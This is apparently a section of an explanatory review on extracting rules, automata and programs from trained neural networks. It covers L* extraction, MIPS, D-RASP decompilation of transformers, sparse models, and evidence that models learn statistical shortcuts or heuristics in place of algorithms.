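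All of this assumes the rules are fixed and correct. A system that also learns the rules can go wrong in more ways. For example, it could swap 0 and 1 when reading only the first bit and learn "1 if the bits match" instead of XOR, and every label would still be right. Marconato and colleagues report that labelling the predicates can make them accurate without recovering the correct rules, and that no known remedy deals with all of these joint errors in predicates and rules. Writing the type theory by hand avoids these errors, but it requires someone who already knows the rules of the domain.

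## Extracting rules, automata and programs from a trained network

When nobody knows the rules of a domain in advance, people can train an ordinary network on examples and look for the rules afterwards. The methods differ in how much of the network they use. Some only run it on chosen inputs, some also record its hidden states (the vectors it computes on the way to an answer), and some start from its weights.

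### Extraction by queries

Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed TREPAN in the mid-1990s. It treats the network as a black box, querying it with inputs and building a decision tree from the outputs, as El-Din, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Bern2Edge* (2026). A decision tree is a branching series of questions about an input that ends in a label. An ordinary tree learner runs short of data near the bottom of the tree because every question divides the training examples into smaller groups. TREPAN can avoid this shortage by generating new inputs that reach a given branch and running the network to label them. The finished tree therefore imitates the network, including its mistakes.

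Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extract finite automata from recurrent networks. Unlike a decision tree, which needs a fixed list of features, an automaton can process strings of any length. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates its hidden state after each symbol, much as an automaton moves between states. Weiss and colleagues use the network to answer the two kinds of query that the L* algorithm makes. They answer a membership query, which is about a single string, by running the network once on that string. An equivalence query is about a whole proposed automaton, and the answer must include a counterexample if the automaton and the network disagree on any string.

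Suppose a network has learned parity, so that it accepts a string of 0s and 1s if the number of 1s is even. L* starts with one state, for the empty string, and tests what happens when it adds each symbol.

| String | Network's output | What L* concludes |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | The starting state; call it "even" |
| 0 | accept | Reading 0 in "even" leads back to "even" |
| 1 | reject | Reading 1 in "even" leads to a new state, "odd" |
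| 10 | reject | Reading 0 in "odd" leads back to "odd" |
| 11 | accept | Reading 1 in "odd" leads to "even" |

After five runs of the network, both states have an arrow for each symbol, and L* proposes this two-state automaton.

So far L* has treated strings with the same output as leading to the same state, and the equivalence query tests that assumption. If the network wrongly accepts 111, which the automaton rejects, then 111 is a counterexample. Adding a 1 to the empty string gives 1, which the network rejects, but adding a 1 to 11 gives 111, which it accepts. The empty string and 11 therefore cannot lead to the same state, so L* adds a third state. This moves the automaton away from parity and closer to the network's actual behavior, which extraction aims to capture.

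The equivalence query is the hard part, because there are infinitely many strings to compare. Weiss and colleagues approximate it by dividing the space of hidden states into regions and treating each region as one state of a second automaton, which they compare with the one from L*. Their method is not purely black-box, because it uses the hidden states.

In the parity example, the method could start with a single region. The automaton from L* is in "even" after the empty string and in "odd" after 1, but the network's hidden states after these two strings lie in the same region. One of the two automata must be wrong, so the method runs the network on both strings. The network accepts one and rejects the other, so the region is too coarse, and a standard classifier splits it in two. If the network had accepted both strings, the automaton from L* would have been wrong, and 1 would have been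 a counterexample. The comparison continues until the two automata agree or time runs out. In practice, the first split creates many regions at once, because otherwise the automata can agree too early.

Every counterexample is genuine, because the method confirms it on the network. Agreement between the automata, however, doesn't prove that they match the network. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) points out that a recurrent network may not be equivalent to any finite automaton, even if it was trained on a regular language and generalises well.

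Weiss and colleagues trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata and allowed 30 seconds for each extraction. In 36 cases, the method recovered the exact language the network had trained on. They also tried an older approach, which divides every dimension of the hidden state into equal intervals. It often produced automata with more than 60,000 states and had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

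The method is also good at finding mistakes. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, was 100% accurate on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the extraction showed that the network also wrongly accepted "25.net". Random testing found no such error in 400 seconds. But the extraction did not show what the network had learned instead. After three minutes, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, which did little better than chance on the training set.

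Another network had learned to recognise balanced parentheses, which no finite automaton can do at every nesting depth. Each counterexample extended the extracted automaton by about one level of nesting, until it reached a depth of eight and agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings. When the search for counterexamples used random strings instead of comparing automata, the extracted automaton reached a depth of two and agreed on 87.12%. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies the same approach to transformers and extracts Moore machines, automata that produce an output in every state.

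### From hidden states to Python

An automaton can be a needlessly large description of a simple algorithm. To keep a running total, it needs a separate state for every possible total, while a program can store the total in one variable. Michaud, Liao and colleagues therefore extract Python programs in *Opening the AI black box* (2024). Their system, MIPS, searches for variables in a recurrent network's hidden state, then searches for formulas that update them.

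MIPS first searches for the smallest network that solves the task perfectly. The weights of such a network still look random, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, rotating the space of hidden states leaves every output unchanged if the surrounding weights are adjusted to compensate. MIPS uses this freedom to choose coordinates in which many of the weights are 0 or 1, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. When the task is to sum the last five numbers, the unsimplified program updates five interdependent variables using constants such as 480 and 187, while the simplified program stores those five numbers and adds them up.

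MIPS then looks for discrete variables. In a network trained to add binary numbers, the hidden states from thousands of steps formed four tight clusters, the number that two bits would produce. MIPS tried all 24 ways of labelling the clusters 00, 01, 10 and 11, and kept the labelling that gave the shortest program. One bit was the output digit and the other was the carry. Trying every labelling soon becomes impractical, because the 16 clusters of a four-bit state can be labelled in about 2 × 10¹³ ways.

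MIPS detects integers by looking for regular spacing in a hidden unit's values. For example, the gaps between the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5. These values equal 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2, so a unit that takes them probably represents the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5.

Once the state consists of bits or integers, the network becomes a lookup table, and MIPS searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce it. For binary addition, it found that the new digit is the XOR of the carry and the two input digits, and that the new carry is 1 if at least two of those three are 1. For parity, it found that the new state is the XOR of the old state and the input, which describes the same two-state automaton as above. MIPS then puts the formulas into a Python loop.

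As in the example from Tegmark's 2023 talk, Michaud and colleagues proved the addition program correct after translating it into Dafny by hand. They describe the proof as covering any binary numbers, but the published version requires inputs of exactly ten bits. There are only about a million pairs of ten-bit numbers, so a computer could have checked them all.

MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks in its benchmark (52%). GPT-4 Turbo, which much stronger models have since replaced, solved 30 from examples alone. The benchmark includes only tasks that a recurrent network had learned with 100% accuracy on at least one test batch, so in the 30 tasks MIPS failed, the problem was in extracting the program from the network.

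Michaud and colleagues identify two main reasons why MIPS fails on some networks. In some, the hidden states were close to a regular grid, but noise or curvature put a few entries of the lookup table at the wrong integer. A person could still see the pattern, but the search fails unless a formula fits every entry exactly. Other networks, such as those that find the most frequent number in a list, stored information in continuous variables, while MIPS assumes a finite set of states.

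Network size explains less. Five of the failures involved networks with a single hidden unit. MIPS also succeeded at addition in base 2 but failed in bases 3 to 7, although all six networks had two hidden units. The limit on formula length may have contributed, because the search for non-linear formulas stops at six symbols and the obvious formula for a base-3 digit, (carry + x + y) mod 3, has seven.

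### D-RASP, a language for describing transformers

A transformer stores a vector for each position in its input, and every layer adds to these vectors. Attention heads add information from the current and earlier positions. A small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately. The numbers in a vector usually mean little by themselves, because training mixes many pieces of information across them.

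In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed the first RASP language around these operations. Other researchers later conjectured that if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also solve longer ones. But even if a short program exists, a trained transformer may not use it. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) tests whether trained transformers use such programs by translating the transformers into a dialect called Decompiled RASP, or D-RASP.

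A D-RASP program starts with two variables. At each position, *token* records the symbol and *pos* records the position number. Both are lists with a single 1 and 0 everywhere else. The program builds further variables with four operations.

*Select* scores pairs of positions. For a current position i and an earlier position s, the score is

score(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s)

where q and k are existing variables and A is a matrix. If both variables are *token*, A has a row and a column for every symbol. Each entry shows how much a position with the row's symbol attends to one with the column's symbol.

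*Aggregate* turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average a variable over the positions so far:

weight(i, s) = exp(score(i, s)) / sum of exp(score(i, s′)) over all s′ up to i

Scores of log 2, 0 and 0, for example, give weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Without any scores, the weights are all equal, and aggregating *token* gives each symbol's share of the tokens so far.

An *element-wise operation* applies a function to the variables at each position separately, as an MLP does. Finally, *project* converts a variable into a score for every possible next symbol, and the sum of these scores determines the prediction.

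Huang and colleagues relate D-RASP to C-RASP, an older dialect that researchers had used to study which tasks transformers generalise on. D-RASP programs that round their values, omit *pos* and use only certain matrix entries compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP programs.

### Every such transformer is a program

The central theorem concerns transformers built like the language model GPT-2. Their layer normalisation rescales each vector by a factor that depends on how spread out its numbers are. The theorem assumes that replacing this factor with a constant, which makes the step linear, changes nothing. Under that assumption, some D-RASP program has exactly the same output as the transformer on every input, and the transformer's weights determine the whole program.

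The proof begins with the vector that enters the first layer:

vector(i) = E · token(i) + P · pos(i)

The matrices E and P hold the transformer's vectors for symbols and positions, and each input vector is the sum of one of each. An attention head compares two input vectors using two more matrices, Q and K. Multiplying out the comparison gives four terms: symbol with symbol, symbol with position, position with symbol, and position with position. Each term is a *select* operation. The symbol-with-symbol matrix, EᵀQᵀKE, has one row and one column per symbol regardless of how wide the transformer's vectors are, so a person may be able to read it.

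The head's output then splits into aggregated versions of *token* and *pos*. The proof repeats this split for every layer, so each route information can take through the transformer gets its own variable.

The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. Each head makes a new version of every existing variable, so a layer with four heads multiplies the number of variables by five. Huang and colleagues also try to split each MLP into separate functions of single variables, which doubles the number. Over four layers, the program grows from 2 variables to 20, 200, 2,000 and then 20,000. Every head also needs a *select* operation for each pair of variables. A transformer with one layer of four heads becomes a program of 56 lines, and one with four such layers becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

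### Pruning the program

Most of these connections have almost no effect on the output. Huang and colleagues use causal interventions to find the ones that matter. They replace the signal along a connection with a constant and check whether the transformer's predictions change. If the predictions stay the same, the connection can be removed.

Testing millions of connections one at a time would take too long, so they give each connection a gate and train all the gates together by gradient descent. The loss is

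difference from the original predictions + λ × number of connections kept

A larger λ gives a shorter program that matches the transformer less well. The pruning works in three stages, beginning with whole heads and MLPs, which avoids writing out the full program. The same training finds the constants that replace layer normalisation.

For finding the most frequent symbol in a string, the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program shrank to the same three lines. These compute the share of each symbol, convert the shares into scores and predict the symbol with the highest score.

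The surviving matrices and functions still consist of trained numbers. Huang and colleagues try to replace each one with a primitive from a hand-written library. One primitive matrix selects positions with the same symbol as the current position, and another selects the previous position. One primitive function replaces the largest entry of a list with 1 and the rest with 0. Primitives replaced 34% of the *select* operations, 30% of the *project* operations and 19% of the MLPs. Further training pushed the entries of the remaining matrices towards zero or other whole numbers, and people interpreted these matrices by inspection.

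Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if its match accuracy is at least 90%, a threshold they say they chose by common sense. An input counts as a match only if the program and the transformer make the same prediction at every position that mattered in training. If an output has 50 symbols and errors are independent, the program has to agree with the transformer on about 99.8% of the individual symbols to reach the threshold. But a successful program may still disagree on one input in ten, and those inputs could all be of the same kind. The finished programs had an average match accuracy of 95%.

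Because each program starts as a near-exact translation of the weights, it is more likely to be faithful than an automaton built from outputs, but the later steps make this less certain. For example, training the remaining matrices on the original task could move the program towards the right answer and away from what the transformer does. The only safeguard is match accuracy, which compares only outputs.

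### Which transformers gave up a program

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. A transformer counted as generalising if it got at least 90% of the longest inputs right. The table shows the best transformer's result on each task.

| Result | Algorithmic tasks | Formal languages |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised, program found | Most frequent symbol; majority of bits; three interleaved majorities; sorting; counting from one number to another; copying without repeated symbols; the same in reverse; copying without repeated pairs | Only 1s; repeats of 10; four alternating runs of 0s and 1s; brackets up to 2, 4 or 12 deep; an even number of *a*'s; runs of *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e* in order; *a*'s and *b*'s, then *d*, then *b*'s and *c*'s |
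| Generalised, no program found | None | No three 0s in a row; brackets up to 3 deep; a multiple of four *a*'s; repeats of *abab*; strings ending in 0 and then any number of 2s |
| Did not generalise, no program found | Copying with repeats; parity; binary addition | No odd run of 1s before an odd run of 0s; even numbers of both 0s and 1s; counts of 0s and 1s that differ by a multiple of three |

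The method thus worked on 17 of the 22 tasks where the transformer generalised and on none of the other six. Parity and binary addition are among the failures, although MIPS extracted both from recurrent networks. The best transformer got only 63.2% of the longest parity inputs right, so it had not learned a general method to extract. The method also failed on brackets up to three deep. That failure probably has more to do with the particular transformer than with the task, since the method worked for depths 2, 4 and 12.

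Random variation in training also affects whether a transformer generalises and whether it yields a program. Huang and colleagues trained ten more transformers for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed. Of these 80, 56 generalised and 56 yielded a program, and the link between the two was strong but not exact. For the interleaved majorities, two transformers yielded programs although none of the ten generalised. For copying without repeated pairs, all ten generalised but only seven yielded programs. Different seeds often gave the same program. For example, all ten transformers for the most frequent symbol did so.

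Part of the link also comes from how Huang and colleagues measure success. A program has to match the transformer on inputs of up to 150 symbols, and a transformer that fails on long inputs may behave erratically on them. They therefore took six transformers that were almost perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and compared programs with them on short inputs only. Three of the six now yielded a program.

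### A program for nested brackets

One of the shortest programs comes from a transformer that learned strings of brackets nested at most four deep, with *a* as the opening bracket and *b* as the closing one. At each position, the transformer predicts which symbols are allowed next. With its variables renamed, the program is:

1. shares = aggregate(token), with equal weights
2. allowed = element-wise operation(shares)
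3. scores = project(allowed), with each entry passed on unchanged
4. prediction = sigmoid(scores)

The sigmoid turns each score into a separate number between 0 and 1, so several symbols can be allowed at once.

The first line computes only shares, but the rule about depth requires a count of open brackets. The program solves this with the marker that begins every string. The marker occurs exactly once, so its share is 1 divided by the length so far. According to Huang and colleagues, the second line allows another *a* if the share of *a* minus the share of *b* is less than four times the share of the marker, which means that fewer than four brackets are open. The second line also allows *b* if there are more *a*'s than *b*'s, and allows the string to end if there are equally many.

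| String so far, after the marker | Share of *a* | Share of *b* | Share of the marker | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a b* | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | *a* or the end |
| *a a b* | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | *a* or *b* |
| *a a a a* | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | *b* |

In the last row, the difference is 4/5, which is not less than 4 × 1/5, so the program does not allow a fifth opening bracket.

However, the rule in the second line is a human interpretation of the operation. No primitive matched the operation, so it is still a small trained function, like the primitives in NEO. Huang and colleagues illustrate the rule with the function's outputs on 11 sample inputs.

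The program for copying a string without repeated symbols consists entirely of primitives. Each position first fetches the symbol before it. To continue a copy of 14, 23, 6, 9 after 23, the program finds the position whose preceding symbol is 23 and outputs the symbol at that position, 6. Researchers had previously found attention heads that do this in language models and named them induction heads.

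### Networks that are readable by construction

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) instead restricts a transformer before training so that its weights will correspond to a program. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains that each variable has its own section of the transformer's vectors, so different pieces of information cannot mix. Every variable has a fixed number of possible values, and each part of the transformer reads particular variables and writes new ones. Training adjusts the probabilities of the discrete choices by gradient descent. A fixed procedure then converts the trained network into a program that people can run in an ordinary debugger.

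The program explains every part of the network, but the restrictions make training harder. Friedman and colleagues found that their transformers performed worse on longer inputs and did not reliably learn concise solutions. They concede that the programs can still be complicated and unintuitive.

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) train their Discrete Transformer so that its choices gradually become discrete, then fit formulas to its parts. The method performs about as well as MIPS on the discrete tasks both can attempt. It also handles tasks with continuous intermediate values, which were one of the main obstacles for MIPS.

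Other networks are readable as logical formulas. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1:

not x = 1 − x

x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)

x or y = min(1, x + y)

A neuron in these networks multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. With two inputs, weights of 1 and a bias of −1, it computes x + y − 1, replacing negative results with 0, which is "x and y". With a bias of 0, it computes "x or y". A weight of −1 negates an input, so weights of −1 and 1 with a bias of 1 give "not x, or y". A person can therefore read an exact formula for the whole network neuron by neuron.

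This works only if training ends with suitable whole-number weights. One of Leandro's training methods makes small adjustments to a continuous copy of the weights but runs the network with rounded ones. It reached whole-number weights in every trial on six standard datasets. Some combinations of whole numbers still match no logical connective. The extraction then substitutes the closest formula it can find, so the result is approximate.

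Leandro also extends the approach to deeper networks by using residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The neuron that merges the two always has two inputs, each with a weight of 1. Leandro proves that this neuron computes "and" if its bias is −1 and "or" if its bias is 0. The theorem covers only these merging neurons, so the layers between them may still have no exact formula.

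On MONK-3, a standard test about classifying imaginary robots, the network learned the formula

not (body_shape or jacket_colour)

and classified 97.2% of the robots correctly. Leandro describes this as capturing the true rule, but it captures only part of it. In the original problem, a robot belongs to the class if its body is not octagonal and its jacket is not blue, or if its jacket is green and it holds a sword. The formula matches the first condition, if its two features stand for an octagonal body and a blue jacket. Of the 432 possible robots, 12 meet only the second condition, and missing exactly those gives 97.2%. The formula can therefore be an exact description of the network and still leave out part of the rule behind the data.

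These designs do not explain existing networks, but one can train a readable network to imitate an existing one. El-Din and colleagues do this with a compact network whose neurons compute adjustable polynomials. They derive rules from the shapes of the polynomials, losing about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. However, the rules describe the imitation, which may work differently from the original.

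### The largest networks so far

Among the methods that start from an ordinary trained network, L* and D-RASP decompilation have worked on networks with millions of parameters, while MIPS has worked only on much smaller ones.

| Method | Largest network with a successful extraction | What the network had learned |
|---|---|---|
| L* | Recurrent, two layers, hidden size 500 | A random automaton with 10 states |
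| MIPS | Recurrent, 7 hidden units | The sum of the last seven numbers |
| D-RASP decompilation | Transformer, four layers of four heads, vectors of 256 numbers | The most frequent symbol |

The transformer has roughly three million parameters, if its layers have the standard GPT-2 proportions, and the recurrent network in the first row has a little over two million. But all three extracted objects were small: ten states, fewer than 20 lines of Python and three lines of D-RASP. For L* and D-RASP, the simplicity of what the network had learned seems to matter more than its size. L* found accurate ten-state automata for networks with a hidden size of 500, but no accurate automaton for the email network. Weiss and colleagues suspect that this network's behaviour was too complicated for any small automaton.

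Each of these networks was also trained on a single task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short program, because it has to learn grammar, facts about the world and many other things. They think it plausible that language models contain small programs for particular tasks, because induction heads work the same way as their program for copying. They have not yet tried to extract such a program from a language model.

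## When a network has no compact program to extract

Every trained network is already a program, made up of its weights and the code that runs them. Extraction is useful only if a much shorter program does the same thing, and such a program may exist even if an attempt to extract it fails. When D-RASP decompilation failed on transformers that generalised well, either the method missed a short program or the transformers had none. No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest equivalent program in general, so searching harder cannot settle the question. Researchers instead have to test how the network behaves on unusual inputs and what happens when they change its internal state.

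### High accuracy without the algorithm

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear example of a network that did not learn an algorithm that solves its task. The network was BERT, a language model from 2018, trained on simple logic problems. A problem might state that Alice is happy and calm, that happy implies brave, and that brave and calm together imply kind, then ask whether Alice is kind. A short algorithm called forward chaining solves all such problems by repeatedly adding the conclusion of every rule whose conditions it has already proved. The problems used up to 30 adjectives and 120 rules, and needed at most six steps.

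BERT is large enough to hold this algorithm. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that one layer parsed the text and each later layer carried out one step. This version solved every problem of up to ten steps.

They then trained BERT in the ordinary way on problems from two generators. The "rule-first" generator draws facts and rules at random, then computes whether the query follows. The "label-first" generator assigns each adjective a truth value, then draws facts and rules consistent with those values. Either can produce any problem in the class. The table gives accuracy in percent by the number of steps a problem needs.

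| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Label-first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

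Forward chaining would score 100% in every row. The trained BERT scored little better than chance on some problems from the same class, so it had learned something other than forward chaining.

### Why logic problems contain statistical shortcuts

At least part of what BERT had learned was a statistical shortcut, a surface regularity that predicts the right answer in the training data without reasoning. (This differs from the reasoning shortcuts of classifiers combined with fixed rules.) One such regularity involves the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so queries tend to be true more often when there are more rules. In the rule-first data, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. This pattern follows from logic, so almost any method of generating problems will produce a similar one. A "true" answer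 is also more likely when there are more facts and less likely when rules have more conditions.

Zhang and colleagues removed the first cue by balancing true and false answers at each number of rules up to 80. Training on the balanced data raised accuracy on six-step label-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%. BERT had evidently relied on the cue, but after training on the balanced data it still got nearly a third of these problems wrong.

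Removing several cues together requires generating many more problems. Among rule-first problems with 15 facts and a certain average rule length, 97.5% of answers are "true". Balancing that group means keeping the 2.5% that are false and an equal number of true ones. This discards 95% of the problems, so the generator has to produce 20 times as many. Fixing the number of rules as well raises this to about 56 times.

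This difficulty comes from generating problems at random and throwing most of them away. One could instead take a provable problem and change the conclusions of a few rules until the query no longer follows, which leaves all three counts unchanged. These edits might introduce new cues, so the argument that shortcuts are nearly always present is stronger than the argument that removing the known ones is infeasible.

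### What later models do

Later language models write out their steps, whereas BERT had to answer at once. *Logic-RL* (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about three to seven people, each of whom always lies or always tells the truth. The model also solved puzzles with eight people. This tested it on larger puzzles, not on a new way of sampling the same ones, but solving a puzzle requires identifying every liar, which would be hard to do from surface counts.

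The training data still matter. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) found that models trained only on hard examples failed to generalise, while models also trained on simple examples learned a step-by-step algorithm that worked on harder problems than any in training.

A model that writes out its steps can still learn shortcuts. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that sees its whole chain of thought can use text outside the current subtask as a cue, which fails when that text changes. Solving each subtask in a separate context prevents this. Current models can therefore learn a general procedure, but high accuracy on problems like those in training is poor evidence that they have.

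### Arithmetic from many small rules

A network can also compute correct answers on a range of inputs without following one algorithm. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" when the answer is a single token, so the models can't write out intermediate steps. They replaced activations with those from other prompts to find the neurons that affect the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to compute the answers.

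Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers, and many directly raise the scores of matching answers. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. If a second raises the scores of answers that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of answers from 140 to 165, only 158 matches all three. It therefore gets the highest total score, although no single neuron performs the subtraction.

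An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern, or heuristic. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts that heuristic applied to from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The other heuristics still supported the right answer.

About half a million additions have a sum of at most 1,000. A list of 3,200 rules is much shorter than a table of all those sums, but much longer than the schoolbook method, and nothing in it extends to longer numbers.

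Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a more compact account. Nikankin and colleagues also studied two of their three models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number as a position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10 works like a ten-hour clock, where adding 5 to 7 moves the hand from 7 to 2, the last digit of 12. When they replaced GPT-J's representation of a number with one fitted to this shape, the replacement had about 86% of the original's effect on the right answer. However, they could not isolate the algorithm's central step, which turns the positions of the two inputs into the position of the sum.

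The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that depends on the circle of period 10 will respond to numbers with the same last digit, and one that depends on the circle of period 100 may respond to a range of numbers. Thousands of seemingly separate rules could then come from one structure, and starting with the right variables would give a shorter description. That description is still incomplete, because formulas based on the circles gave about 75% of the performance of the neurons' actual inputs.

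Two studies also suggest that models reuse this machinery. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes how Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14 and converting the result to February. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found a common set of neurons used for arithmetic in symbols, word problems and Python code. When a Llama model solved a problem in one format but not another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful attempt to the failed one corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions. But the activations come from layers where the answer is already present, so the repair may just copy the answer, which makes it weaker evidence about how the model computed it.

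### Carries that are not symbols

Longer numbers require carrying. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on the language model Olmo-3-7B and could recover the carries. Dalton then tried to switch a carry between 0 and 1 inside the model and checked whether only the expected digit of the answer changed. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap succeeded on 12.5% of 64 test pairs in the fully trained model. Replacing whole activations never succeeded. These failures have several possible explanations.

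A probe can find information that the model does not use. Other possible explanations Dalton lists are distributed computation, non-linear representations, badly placed interventions and a wrong assumption about what a carry is. Dalton notes that the results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, provide evidence for the last of these in another model, Qwen3-4B. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The carry into the hundreds is 1, but one can also compute a continuous quantity:

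14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Rounding this quantity down gives the carry. Wen and colleagues found that the model's activations vary smoothly with the quantity. They describe the model as estimating it with some random noise and then rounding. If so, mistakes should cluster when the quantity is near a whole number, and they did.

Larger models make similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and reply with only the answer. Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were mostly carrying when a column added up to 9 or not carrying when a column added up to 10. In these cases, the continuous quantity is between 0.9 and 1.1, close to the threshold. These "close carries" and misaligned digits together explained 87.9% of its errors and 62.9% of GPT-5's, although most of GPT-5's were misalignments.

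"Estimate the carry, then round down" is a short program with a random element. A search for a variable that is always exactly 0, 1 or 2 would miss it, much as MIPS failed on networks that stored information in continuous variables. A network can therefore appear to have no compact program because the formal language used in the search is too narrow.

### Variables spread over many neurons

Networks can also store more concepts than they have neurons, which is called superposition. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts by the activations (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), so that neither neuron corresponds to a single concept. If only the second concept is present, the dot product of the activations with each concept's pattern is about 1 for the second concept and −0.5 for the other two, so a threshold at 0 identifies it. This also works when any two concepts are present, but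 if all three are, the activations cancel out. The scheme therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this by rewriting activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Many of the resulting features match recognisable concepts, and researchers have used them to trace computations in production models, but the results for extraction are limited. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such method needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour. Another did not fully explain the model's attention patterns, and it gave clean diagrams only for one prompt at a time, which makes each diagram more like a record of a single run than a program.

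Gao and colleagues instead trained new transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 small tasks, they then removed everything a model did not need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model with the same training loss.

The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quote and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the quote and copies its type to the end.

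Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over the text so far, much as the D-RASP program for brackets computes shares. A long list dilutes the average, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Because the mistake was unexpected, predicting it is good evidence that their description of the circuit is faithful. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on the same lists.

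Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues have not kept them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with maps that convert each model's activations into the other's. In one test, they changed the sparse model's activations from representing "double quote" to representing "single quote" and mapped the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to choose a single quote. They tested only two such changes and call the results preliminary.

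Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how many individual weights have a short description. For each weight, a language model wrote a small Python test for when the weight matters. The test had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect while applying to no more than half of the text. On new text, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. In the ordinary model with the lowest rate, 12% had passed on the text used to write the tests, so most of those descriptions fit only that sample. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description, and the tests cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

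### Equal scores, different computations

A small circuit in a sparse model shows that a compact solution to the task exists, but an ordinary model with the same loss may work differently. For example, the two versions of BERT have the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy on easy rule-first problems, yet only one runs forward chaining. Similarly, Kantamneni and Tegmark mention that some small transformers trained on clock arithmetic use the "Clock" method, while others use a different one called "Pizza".

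Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain why training might favour the wrong solution. In a Bayesian analysis, each solution has an approximate cost after n examples:

cost = n × loss + λ × log n

Here λ measures complexity, and is lower when a broad region of weights gives almost the same result. As an invented example, suppose a shortcut has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, and the correct algorithm has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50. With 10,000 examples, the analysis favours the shortcut because its score is lower, at about 1,192 compared with 1,460 for the algorithm. Beyond about 43,000 examples, it favours the algorithm. If both fit the data equally well, the one with the lower λ is always favoured, and more data of the same kind will not change that.

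This is only a guide, because ordinary training is not Bayesian inference. It also measures simplicity in terms of weights, so a solution that is simple in that sense may be long when written in Python, and a short program may be hard for a network to represent.

A program that explains the training data, or even one that explains another network with the same scores, is therefore only a hypothesis about the network in question. Testing it requires finding inputs on which the candidate programs disagree.

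### Reasoning well without symbols inside

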